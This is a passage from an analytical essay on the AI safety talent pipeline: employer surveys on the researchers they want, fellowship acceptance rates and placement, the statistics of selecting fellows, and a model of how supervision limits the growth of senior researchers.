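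Employers wanted few Connectors, though they still thought ideas were important. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people did not have very good ones. Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record. MATS and similar programmes received many applications from inexperienced would-be Connectors, but there were few jobs for them.

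One reader, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, objected that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager and that a lack of managers would probably limit its growth. MATS replied with an estimate that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. A lab might therefore need a manager most urgently and still need Iterators in greater numbers, and the order of preference in the table does not distinguish urgency from quantity.

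The other objection was that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Few want a second, but new organisations need founders. MATS answered that it had deliberately said little about the needs of new organisations. This is a serious gap because McAleese's lists suggest that the technical workforce has grown mostly through new organisations. Interviews with current employers probably understate the value of people who could start new organisations.

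### From the first-choice candidate to the independent worker

Later in 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, and seven from other organisations. In the resulting *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, those at the forum rated leadership and strategy the most valuable skills to recruit for, at 6.8 out of 7, and philosophical training the least valuable, at 3.0.

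The new questions about money were closer to the choices employers really face. On average, respondents would have needed about $89,000 to accept their second choice for a junior post instead of their first, and $455,000 for a senior post. To leave the post empty, they would have needed $272,000 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. The 2018 averages were about $1.05 million and $7.4 million, but those were for losing an existing employee from all work for three years, so the drop does not show that staff had become less valuable.

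Rethink Priorities also calculated that the median respondent valued a second-choice junior candidate at about $95,000, which may be no more than it costs to employ one. If so, employers would often be right to leave a junior post empty when their first choice turns it down. But some respondents found the questions too difficult, and the organisers had picked many respondents for their knowledge of the movement's branding and funding. It is unclear how far the results apply to AI safety.

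*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 heads of organisations. They had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Several thought that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or a fellowship, could be enough preparation for jobs outside technical research. The results appeared in a newsletter for job hunters and include no counts, so readers cannot tell how many employers wanted each kind of candidate.

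MATS Research carried out 23 more interviews in the last quarter of 2025, with hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, think tanks, non-profits, companies and government bodies. John Teichman conducted them all and wrote the report. In technical research, employers were notably short of senior people to supervise others, so they typically wanted experienced researchers who could set their own direction and contribute straight away.

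As in 2024, technical employers mostly wanted Iterators. But most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more routine experimental work. Demand for Amplifiers was growing too, especially for people who could run projects across organisations or turn technical results into policy. Candidates lacked practical skills such as finding their way around a large codebase and coordinating with other teams. In governance, the main gap was direct experience of government.

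BlueDot came to a similar conclusion in 2026, after speaking to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers had trouble finding people who could lead a piece of work without help and who also cared deeply about the risks from AI. A suitable research lead, for example, would be a recognised expert who had taken projects from the choice of question to publication. Candidates did not need years in AI safety if they had done excellent work on something similar. Motivation mattered partly because these employers had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the pay at large technology companies. BlueDot's candidate profiles combined what different employers had said, so perhaps no single employer wanted everything in them.

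### How far to trust the answers

The evidence is weakest for governance. yams and colleagues left governance organisations out of their analysis because they had too little data on them, and MATS Research had fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. In spring 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still found almost no public information about what policy organisations need. The table of preferences and the forecast about Connectors apply only to technical research.

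The surveyors also have an interest in the results. MATS and BlueDot train newcomers, 80,000 Hours advises them, and all three look more useful if the field is short of staff. The main finding of the 2025 interviews, that employers cannot absorb junior researchers, still seems credible, because MATS produces mostly junior researchers and has little to gain from reporting it. Some of the recommendations suit MATS better. For instance, standard written evaluations from mentors would make fellowships like its own more important to employers. BlueDot's advice deserves more suspicion, because BlueDot concludes that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of background knowledge about AI safety and then recommends its own free 30-hour course.

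The choice of interviewees also weakens these findings. MATS Research picked organisations according to its own understanding of the field, and calls the result a synthesis of impressions. BlueDot does not name the employers it spoke to, and MATS promised its interviewees anonymity in 2024, so some of the same people may have supplied several of these findings. The agreement between MATS and BlueDot is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two random samples would be.

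A reader of the 2026 report asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 findings held up. They found the new report convincing but worried that the jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers might never appear. MATS replied that it had made no formal assessment, but thought the three types were still useful and the emphasis was shifting. Labs still wanted Iterators, but they expected AI to replace much of what Iterators do within a few years, and were starting to look for Iterators with a Connector's judgement. MATS judged the earlier predictions "directionally correct, but subject to change" and suggested checking again in two years.

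That verdict is generous, because there was little to check. In 2024, the interviewees did not consistently predict the same future needs, and yams and colleagues presented their ranking as valid only for that moment. Employers say the demand for Iterators has lasted. The forecast about Connectors is more definite and can be tested in late 2027.

Employers' stated needs can change faster than people can train for them. Operations was among the most wanted skills in the 2018 survey of effective altruist leaders. A year later, mentions of it had fallen by 16, the largest drop for any skill, after CEA adjusted for the different number of replies. The organisations may have filled their posts, or the drop may only reflect a change in who answered. A Connector takes years to develop, so someone who starts now has to guess what employers will want around 2030.

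None of the surveys tracked whom the employers later hired, how long their posts stayed open or what pay they offered. An employer can easily say it wants an experienced, independent researcher, and managers in most fields would probably say the same. Hiring records would show how often employers settle for someone more junior or hire nobody.

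## Many applicants, few places: entry and selection

Few employers publish their hiring records, but fellowships have published a good deal about how many applicants they reject. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. In an undated comment, Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, put the rate at about 15%, presumably for some time in between, and said that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers.

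Other programmes are about as hard to get into. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate below 3% at many fellowships, based on its author's unpublished research. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, Pivotal estimated its own rate at 3.5%. SPAR, which is online and unpaid, took about 18% in autumn 2025, according to yeedrag, an applicant who blogged about trying seven programmes. yeedrag believed ERA, a paid in-person fellowship, took about 1%.

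Entry may have stopped getting harder. Pivotal guesses that acceptance rates across the field have stayed roughly the same for two years, because programmes have grown as fast as interest in them. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, according to its retrospective on that cohort. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned website whose reliability is discussed below, reports that MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants in summer 2026. That is 5.5%, slightly above the previous year's rate, although the two figures may count applicants differently.

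These rates also understate the chance of getting in somewhere, because the same people apply to many programmes. Someone who makes seven applications with a 5% chance each would have a 30% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent, but they are correlated because a weak applicant is weak everywhere. Unsuccessful people also keep applying while successful ones stop, so a programme that takes one applicant in fifty is not necessarily taking the best 2% of the people who could do the work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that some fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that their standards limit them more than the number of places does.

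Applying takes a lot of time. One applicant, yeedrag, spent about 60 hours on seven applications, including 22 hours on MATS. Pivotal still advises most people to apply, and offers a calculator to support this advice. One of its examples is an undergraduate with a 2% chance of success who values the fellowship at £15,500 (just over half of which is experience, contacts and the good they might do), would otherwise earn £3,000, and spends £80 worth of time on the application. Pivotal adds £10 for what the applicant learns, so the average gain is 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80, or £180. This may be right for the undergraduate, but when the number of places is fixed, most of what one applicant gains is lost by another. The field as a whole benefits only if the extra applications lead to better selection.

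### How many fellows there are for each job

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish fellowships in 2026. McAleese estimates the workforce at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. If all of it grew at the 21 to 30% a year estimated for technical work, it would add 230 to 330 posts a year, or one for every 6 to 11 fellows.

This ratio is too high, partly because some fellows are not yet looking for a job. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that 72 (11%) had gone on to another fellowship. The true share is probably higher, since people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles.

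Jobs also open when people leave. Nobody has published a departure rate for the field, so the table below assumes that 10% of the workforce leaves each year. McAleese's count misses many people, so the last row uses a workforce of 2,000, close to the lower end of what 80,000 Hours's figures imply when support staff are included.

| Correction (each row includes those above it) | Posts a year | Fellows looking for work | Fellows per post |
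|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230–330 | 2,000–2,500 | 6–11 |
| Leave out the 11% who go on to another fellowship | 230–330 | 1,780–2,220 | 5–10 |
| Add replacements for the 10% of staff who leave | 340–440 | 1,780–2,220 | 4–7 |
| Assume a workforce of 2,000 | 620–800 | 1,780–2,220 | 2–4 |

The last row overstates fellows' chances because it counts every post as open to them. Many posts are in operations or management, and many others go to experienced people who never did a fellowship. If fellows can compete for only half of the posts, there are again between four and seven fellows for each post. On the other hand, some fellows return to a degree or a previous job and don't apply. The figures are rough, but in all of these versions there are more fellows than posts.

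### Where former fellows end up

The placement figures look much better than this. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. Clay's preliminary estimate for all nine fellowships was also about 80%.

If 80% of the 2026 fellows looking for work found it in AI safety, 1,400 to 1,800 people would join the field in one year, more than McAleese's entire count for 2025. Even if fellows took all 620 to 800 posts in the last row of the table, only 28 to 45% of those looking for work would get one that year.

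This is partly because the 80% figure covers earlier, smaller cohorts. MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Kidd. The field's fellowships were expected to produce about five times that number in 2026 alone. MATS is also unusually prestigious, so its alumni probably find jobs more easily than people from short or remote programmes.

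Clay's estimate also has problems, most of which he pointed out. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and judged the profiles by eye with help from AI tools. The dataset includes people who were still doing a fellowship at the time. It covers only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field have less reason to do. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that about 4.5% of alumni, or 30 people, were working at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

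MATS's own alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 is no better as a measure of placement. Its 123 respondents chose to take part and were mostly engaged and successful. The selection website's summary sensibly treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's success, but the table of employers looks wrong because it lists 94% of the respondents from one recent cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% of the same people at frontier labs.

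An 80% placement rate is believable for MATS's older alumni, but it is a poor guide to the prospects of someone who finished a less selective programme in 2026.

### Choosing 120 people from 2,200

Until 2026, each MATS mentor or group of mentors chose fellows mostly independently. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS reviewed applications centrally. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, then graded the remaining applications against a set of written criteria. On the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the total score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%, and applicants scored lower if their research experience was far from the mentors' topics. About 600 people reached the last stage, in which they applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS appears to have relied on AI more heavily than most fellowships do. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found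 that programme staff were usually very sceptical of using it for anything beyond rejecting obvious mismatches.

These details come from *MATS fellow selection*, a website of 31 short, unsigned analyses dated 10 May 2026. Notes about software bugs and facts "saved to project memory" suggest that an AI coding agent wrote much of the text. The data seem genuine. The website has 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025 and mentors' ratings for 106 fellows, equal to 7.3% of the applications, and MATS has publicly said that it accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage that summer. The website's stated purpose, preparing for an autumn 2026 cohort, also fits MATS's announcement of its first autumn fellowship.

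The website's text is less reliable than its tables. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, one of the 31 analyses, describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35% over five cohorts. The 2026 column adds up to only 75%, so the apparent drop in the share of applicants with doctorates, from 28% to 8%, is probably an error. The website is best treated as a draft of an internal analysis.

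To estimate how well any such process could work, suppose that applicants' scores and later performance both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The 5.5% with the highest scores would score, on average, about 2 standard deviations above the pool's average. Because the correlation is 0.5, their average performance would be half as far above the pool's, at about 1 standard deviation, which is better than 84% of applicants. With perfect selection, it would be about 2 standard deviations above, which is better than 98%.

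Selection at this level is far better than a lottery, but the programme would still reject about 90 of the 120 applicants who would have performed best. It would choose about 30 of them, while a lottery would choose six or seven.

A correlation of 0.5 means that scores explain 25% of the variation in performance, roughly the most that MATS's data support. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares the applications of 55 to 67 fellows in each of three earlier cohorts with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, although the accompanying text gives less than 25% for every cohort, which contradicts the last two figures. A statistical model with many inputs and few people also fits partly by luck, which inflates the figures. If the model had five inputs for the earliest cohort and nine for the other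 two, as the description suggests, the standard correction lowers them to about 0%, 23% and 12%.

Applications also look less informative than they are because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, nearly all of whom had strong applications. When a group varies little in one quality, that quality cannot explain much of the difference between its members, an effect called range restriction. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would shrink to about 0.2 among the 120 chosen.

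MATS's 2026 data show a similar effect at an earlier stage. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compared pairs of applicants, one ranked by at least one mentor and one ranked by none. The ranked applicant had the higher total score in 82% of pairs from the whole pool and 68% of pairs from those who reached the last stage, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Range restriction matters for the website's finding about a standard coding test. In three cohorts, an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one 70 to 78% of the time, according to *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*. Yet the correlations between fellows' test scores and their mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, an average of about −0.09 with a margin of error of roughly 0.14. The website recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

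That may be good advice, but the finding does not prove that coding ability is irrelevant. If a programme admits people on the sum of their coding and research skills, and both matter equally for the work, those who get in with low coding scores will be excellent researchers, while many with high coding scores will be weaker at research. The coding score will then barely predict who does well among those admitted, even though it was useful for choosing them. To find out how useful the test is, MATS would have to admit some people without regard to their scores. Mentors already seem to overlook the test in many cases. yeedrag got full marks but no offer from MATS, and knew people who got in with 480 out of 600.

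The ratings are imperfect too. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a single factor accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in their scores. Mentors who liked a fellow's work apparently tended to rate that fellow highly on all four.

People also disagree about what MATS should select for. Critics have argued that applicants optimise for whatever it measures, and that the typical fellow now understands less about why AI might be dangerous. MATS replied that its mentors increasingly want people who can do machine-learning research, which it considers good, and that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. The website does not support the claim about ratings, since the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts. Higher ratings would not have addressed the criticism anyway,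 because the mentors who give them want machine-learning skill.

Applications seem to identify people who are unlikely to succeed. Mentors almost never ranked finalists whose total scores were in the bottom 10–20%. Fine ranking among the strongest 20% is "largely guesswork", according to the website.

### References and work trials

In Teichman's interviews for MATS, the dominant signal in technical hiring was having worked with the candidate directly, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. A former supervisor has watched the candidate for months, whereas the recruiters described in *New talent is coming to AI safety* spent between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each application. One organisation had 670 applications for a single post. Recruiters also complained of résumés that matched the job description implausibly well, from applicants who could not discuss the experience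 they listed.

A reference is most useful when the employer knows the referee's standards. "Excellent" means more from someone who has supervised twenty safety researchers than from a stranger. This is probably part of the reason that, in MATS's 2026 data, references from AI safety organisations were better than other types at predicting which applicants mentors would rank. But in the one earlier cohort where references could be compared with mentors' ratings, references from these organisations predicted the ratings only modestly, and most of the information they provided was already in the rest of the application. Mentors may be giving some weight to familiarity.

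People from outside the field have no such referee, and without one they struggle to get the job that would provide one. The usual solution is a fellowship. In MATS's alumni survey, 21 respondents said the programme had helped them by providing a reference from their mentor, and 30 said it had strengthened their résumé. But fellowships increasingly expect evidence of research as well. According to The Cognitive Revolution, MATS in practice requires a tangible research output. Anthropic's fellowship has less restrictive formal requirements, and *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* states that candidates need no doctorate, machine-learning experience or published papers.

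Work trials, in which a candidate does a sample of the job, are fairer to outsiders because they test ability directly. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that at one organisation, candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. If trials raised the correlation between assessment and performance from 0.5 to 0.7, and every applicant could take one, the average performance of those chosen would be 1.4 standard deviations above the applicant average instead of 1.

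Selection takes up a lot of applicants' time. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total. In-person trials that last several days also exclude people who cannot get a visa or time off work. *New talent is coming to AI safety* roughly calculates that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for a post, they spend 2,000 hours in total, of which only four lead to a job. Even if 90% of the applications are AI-generated and took almost no effort, the serious applicants who fail still spend about 200 hours, not counting longer trials for finalists.

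A trial's usefulness also depends on its design. One candidate took a test that focused on a different skill from the one in the job description.

### Making use of the people who are turned away

Boyd Kane applied to seven fellowships in 2025 and got several rejections before MATS accepted him. His *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* (2026) describes avoidable sources of error in selection. Exam-monitoring software crashed during timed tests, and several programmes set deadlines for the same weekend. Unclear timetables favoured people with more free time over the best candidates.

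Programmes that rejected Kane often wrote that they were impressed by his profile. He proposed that fellowships back this up by writing references for their strongest rejected applicants. In each reference, the fellowship would describe the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explain why it rejected them, and recommend that other programmes fast-track them. Kane thought only the largest fellowships could make this normal.

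Applicants who narrowly miss a place currently get little help of this kind. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all invited people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, whose introductory courses are of little use to someone who almost got into an advanced programme. A few organisations did better, such as ML4Good, which runs introductory training camps and has seven versions of its letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach. The post also suggests that programmes pass promising applicants directly to one another or share a database of them, though it raises doubts about data-protection law, staff time and whether organisations trust one another's judgement.

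Sharing assessments between programmes could improve selection considerably. If two programmes' assessments each have a correlation of 0.5 with applicants' ability, and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two has a correlation of 0.63. The risk is that one programme's mistake would hurt an applicant's chances at the others. At present, someone whom one programme misjudges can still get into another. The applicant yeedrag, for example, did not get into MATS but received offers from Astra and ERA. Sharing only references for strong candidates would keep most of the benefit, with less of this risk than a database that also recorded who had done badly.

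Kane had made a more radical proposal in late 2025. He illustrated the problem with Anthropic's fellowship, which had taken 32 of more than 2,000 applicants, less than 1.6%. He doubted that programmes could ever find enough mentors for everyone able to contribute, but he did not want them to lower their standards. He suggested a public website where researchers would post open questions and organisations would attach money to them. Anyone could try to answer a question and claim the bounty. Newcomers could also learn from the large bounties which questions experienced people considered worth months of work, and a good answer would help them get hired. Open-source software projects and security teams already use bounties in this way.

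To check the answers, Kane suggested using a prediction market, in which people bet on future events. An organisation would bet that no paper on the question would reach a certain number of citations. Researchers with a good answer would bet the other way shortly before publishing and collect the money if their paper reached that number.

The replies were mostly sceptical. One MATS mentor expected an hour of mentoring to produce more research than an hour of setting and judging bounties, because it is hard to find questions that are both important and precise enough. Another reader pointed out that citations favour people who already have academic contacts, and can take a year to arrive. A third wanted to do alignment research but needed an income, and could not work unpaid for nine months for a probable £60,000, since they would get nothing if they failed or a rival published first. They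 would have accepted a grant of £40,000 a year with a smaller bounty on top, but somebody would then have to assess the grant applicants.

Kane accepted that checking was a serious problem and suggested that AI systems could at least filter out weak submissions. Bounties work well for software bugs because anyone can quickly confirm that a bug is gone. They would also suit the parts of safety research where results are easy to check, such as finding an input that defeats a particular safeguard. For most other questions, judging the answers would take the time of the same senior researchers who are too busy to mentor.

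## Senior researchers and the limits of supervision

AI safety employers told MATS that a lack of senior researchers stopped them from taking on juniors. The number of senior researchers today depends on how many people entered the field years ago and became good enough to lead, so the number in a few years will depend on how many juniors the current seniors can train.

### Why senior researchers are scarce

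The field is young, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* shows that it grew slowly from 2010 to 2020 and rapidly since then. The technical organisations on McAleese's list that had opened by the end of 2020 account for 154 FTEs, which is too high for 2020 because the list overstates the early years. Extending Benjamin Todd's figure of about 30 people in 2017 at 27% a year gives about 60 in 2020. So if none of them left, perhaps 60 to 150 people, or between 7 and 20% of the technical workforce, could have six years' experience by the end of 2026. Experienced people from other fields, and from universities that the list omits, add to this number.

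There is little direct data on researchers' experience. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. About three quarters had been doing the work for more than a year, so about a quarter were close to beginners. The figure does not separate senior researchers from people with eighteen months' experience.

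Research taste also takes a long time to develop. A researcher may need months to find out whether a project was worth doing, so a few years provide only a handful of lessons. Fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme thought their taste had improved by 1.35 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.93 for their breadth of knowledge, though these self-ratings may be generous. Mentors judged that 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from a lab's safety team within a year, but only 16% could found a new research organisation, which is closer to what a senior researcher does.

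Nobody seems to have published how long promotion takes in AI safety. The nearest evidence comes from biomedicine. *Becoming Biomedical Faculty* examined how 40 people who went on to academic posts became independent, which meant having the skill, opportunity and desire to design original projects, and control over their own time. Some became more independent partly by learning to manage with little of their supervisor's time. Of the 40, 23 were highly independent during their doctorates, and 37 had been by the end of the temporary research posts that followed. This suggests that becoming independent typically takes several years, even for people who do well. The sample excluded people who never got an academic post, and designing one's own experiments is easier than directing other people's.

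Supervision also takes time away from research. In the same MATS programme, 95% of mentors said taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects. But mentors often said that fellows had advanced those projects, and on average they thought their own mentoring skills had improved by 18%.

Yet many researchers want to mentor. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together asked for 223 fellows when MATS expected to accept 80. This is good evidence that senior researchers are willing to supervise, but weaker evidence that good supervision is plentiful. Twelve advisers rated the applicants, and MATS accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10 and some who scored between 5 and 7. A MATS survey of its alumni found that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time or less experience of mentoring. Supervising someone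 for three months, while MATS provides the office, housing and support staff, is also a much smaller commitment than employing them for years.

### How the number of seniors grows

A simple model shows how these causes fit together. Suppose that each senior supervises k juniors, that training a junior takes T years, and that a share q of juniors become senior at the end. About one junior in T finishes each year, so each senior produces qk/T new seniors a year. If a share d of the seniors leave each year, the number of seniors grows at the rate

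g = qk/T − d.

The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety. Suppose 100 seniors each supervise three juniors (k = 3), training takes four years (T = 4), 40% of juniors who finish become senior (q = 0.4) and 10% of seniors leave each year (d = 0.1). Of the 300 juniors, 75 finish each year and 30 of those become senior. Ten seniors leave, so the total grows by 20, or 20% a year. With five juniors per senior, 125 finish, 50 become senior and growth doubles to 40%. With one junior per senior, the number of new seniors would equal the number who leave, so the total would not grow.

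In this example, growth depends more on training new seniors than on keeping existing ones. Raising k or q by a quarter, or cutting T by a fifth, adds 7.5 percentage points to growth. Cutting departures by a quarter adds only 2.5 points.

The formula overestimates growth in the number of seniors because it assumes that a quarter of the juniors finish each year. In a growing field, recent recruits outnumber people near the end of their training. If every junior takes exactly four years, the number of seniors grows by about 14% a year with three juniors per senior and about 24% with five. The technical workforce as a whole seems to be growing by 20 to 30% a year. If it grew by 25% and the number of seniors by 14%, the number of staff per senior would double in seven or eight years.

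The step from three juniors to five also assumes that the juniors learn just as well, but people in the field told MATS Research that each senior can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers. If the share who become senior fell from 40% to 24% as a result, the number of new seniors would stay the same, while the number of juniors who did not become senior would more than double.

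It is hard to say how many juniors each senior researcher in AI safety currently supervises. MATS had 63 fellows and about 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, or roughly three fellows per mentor. The unsigned website on MATS's selection gives about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort, or close to one fellow per mentor. Neither ratio is a good estimate of k, because several mentors can share a fellow and many mentors supervise other staff in their main jobs.

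Hiring senior researchers from other fields adds to the number directly. If the field starts with 100 seniors, grows by 20% a year and also recruits ten experienced outsiders a year, it has 323 seniors after five years instead of 249. Of the extra 74, 50 are recruits and 24 are the net result of the training those recruits did, so hiring early adds more senior researchers than hiring late. This assumes that outsiders can supervise safety research as soon as they arrive, which is doubtful.

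### Penrose, Brooks, and Cohen and Levinthal

The economist Edith Penrose made a similar argument about businesses. She spent the summer of 1954 inside the Hercules Powder Company, an American chemicals manufacturer, for a research project on how firms grow (Langlois 2024, *Edith Penrose*). She published *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* in 1959.

Penrose argued that a firm's existing managers limit how fast it can expand. Mahoney (2009), in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, summarises the reasoning. Managers become valuable to a firm partly through experience of the firm and of working with one another. The firm cannot hire people who already have that experience, so its existing managers have to train newcomers, which leaves them less time for other work. If the firm grows faster than people can gain this experience, it becomes less efficient. Economists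 call this the Penrose effect.

The limit applies to the speed of growth, and Penrose did not think it set a maximum size. Once managers have learned to handle an expansion, it takes less of their time, and they can plan the next one. The same is true in the supervision model, where 200 seniors can train twice as many juniors as 100 can. Kor and Mahoney (2004) describe the bottleneck in Penrose's theory as top managerial and technical talent, which makes the theory easier to apply to research.

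Penrose wrote about single firms, whereas most of the growth in technical AI safety seems to have come from new organisations. A new organisation does not have to wait for an older one's managers. But its founders are often people who could have supervised juniors at the older one, so the field as a whole is still short of senior researchers.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described a more immediate drawback of hiring in *The Mythical Man-Month*. In his example, a job should take three programmers four months, or 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so the trainer and the two new people use three person-months on something that was not in the plan.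 The team also has to divide the work again among five people. When the month ends, more than seven person-months of work remain for five people to do in one month, and the project finishes as late as it would have without the new staff.

Brooks wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," though he called this rule an outrageous oversimplification. One reason is training, which takes about the same effort for each newcomer. The other is communication. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people have three pairs and six people have fifteen.

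The argument about training carries over to AI safety better than the one about communication. The parts of a large program must work together, whereas two fellows can study different questions and rarely need to speak. Brooks's project also had a deadline two months away. Over several years, a junior who takes up a month of a senior's time can contribute many times as much work in return. Brooks's law is therefore a reason not to hire in the middle of an urgent project, but a poor argument against training people in general. If dangerous AI systems are only a year or two away, though, the whole field is in a similar position to Brooks's manager.

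*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. This original meaning is narrower than the ability to take in people or money. The paper argued that a firm's absorptive capacity depends mostly on what it already knows. An organisation with some expertise in a subject can learn the rest more easily, just as a person who has learned one programming language can more easily learn a second.

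Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could gain this ability quickly by hiring. Specialists also need to know the firm's needs, routines and outside contacts, much of which is unwritten. They cited research that found considerable delays before new technical staff were fully integrated. They also described "lockout", in which a firm that has neglected a subject can't see why new developments in it matter, and so continues to neglect it. An AI safety organisation without any cryptographers may similarly fail to see which cryptographers could help. But Cohen and Levinthal thought that firms innovate best when their staff share enough knowledge to communicate and otherwise know different things, which is a reason to recruit from other fields despite the delay.

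### Research managers

Harlan Mills proposed saving expert time by organising programmers like a surgical team, an idea Brooks adopted. One expert would design and write the program while an administrator, an editor and others handled everything else. The expert would also have a "copilot", a less experienced programmer who knew all the code and could do any part of the job.

Research managers are a version of this for AI safety. They aim to raise k by taking over the parts of supervision that do not need a top researcher. They may also reduce T if fellows waste less time. *Advice for budding research managers* describes the job as centred on people and says it is more important to enjoy helping others than to want to do research. MATS can therefore hire from a wider pool, including people like the former product manager in *About my Job*.

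The measured benefits of research management are modest. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor at MATS reported getting 10% more done because of it and gaining four productive hours. The median fellow reported the same percentage increase and a gain of ten hours. If mentors used all of their 10% to supervise more people, k would rise from 3 to 3.3, and growth in the example would rise from 20% to 23% a year.

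The median mentor also valued the service at $3,000, and the median fellow at $1,000. With about three fellows per mentor, that comes to a combined $2,000 per fellow. This is less than the service would cost if a manager earned $155,000, the middle of MATS's current pay range in Berkeley, and looked after 10 to 15 fellows, as GovAI's manager does. The manager's salary alone would then be about $2,600 to $3,900 per fellow over three months. The comparison is rough, because it uses valuations from 2024 and salaries from 2026, and a few people who benefited greatly could make the average valuation much higher than the median. But it doesn't support the idea that research managers multiply what a mentor can do.

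MATS's estimate that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators is far more optimistic. It probably refers to people who understand the research well enough to lead a team, which MATS's research managers do not have to do. Research managers also need managers. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* describes a post that starts with responsibility for three or four research managers. With 10 to 15 fellows per research manager, one senior manager could oversee support for 30 to 60 fellows, so this extra layer requires few people.

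### Peers and AI tools

Juniors can also learn from one another. If third-years help first-years, a senior can take on more people, which again raises k. University laboratories already work this way. *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities* found that 26 of 32 students learned their experimental techniques mainly from senior students or postdocs (researchers who have recently finished their doctorates). In MATS's alumni survey, 82% of respondents said their peers had provided a significant part of the programme's value or the most valuable part, compared with 72% for mentorship.

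These results are encouraging, but the biomedical students were talking about technique. A third-year student can show a newcomer how to run an experiment, but may be no better at judging whether it is worth running. The MATS alumni had mentors as well as peers, so we can't tell from their answers how they would have done with peers alone. Peer supervision probably works best when seniors choose the projects and leave daily questions to others. It also gives older juniors practice in supervising, which may raise q.

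AI feedback could raise k in the same way, and reduce T if juniors get useful criticism within minutes instead of waiting for a weekly meeting. No published trial has tested whether AI feedback makes AI safety researchers senior any sooner, and the closest evidence is discouraging. MATS Research heard in late 2025 that senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than juniors did. Seniors noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and built systems that somebody later had to rewrite.

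AI models have improved a great deal since those interviews and may now make fewer of these mistakes. Those juniors were also using AI to produce work rather than to criticise their own. A junior who writes a research plan and then asks a model for objections may learn more than one who asks the model for the plan.

AI could also make the shortage worse. Employers expect seniors to give routine experiments to AI systems. If seniors do this and take on one junior each instead of three, their own output may rise, but in the model above the number of seniors stops growing.

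### Mid-career entrants

Someone with ten years' experience elsewhere may already know how to plan a project and manage people, and so may need less training in AI safety. This would reduce T and perhaps raise q. Suppose that each senior gives one of three places to a mid-career recruit, and that half of these recruits become senior after two years. Growth in the example rises from 20% to 35% a year. The change increases growth as long as more than a fifth of the mid-career recruits succeed, because a fifth succeeding in two years produces seniors at the same rate as two fifths succeeding in four.

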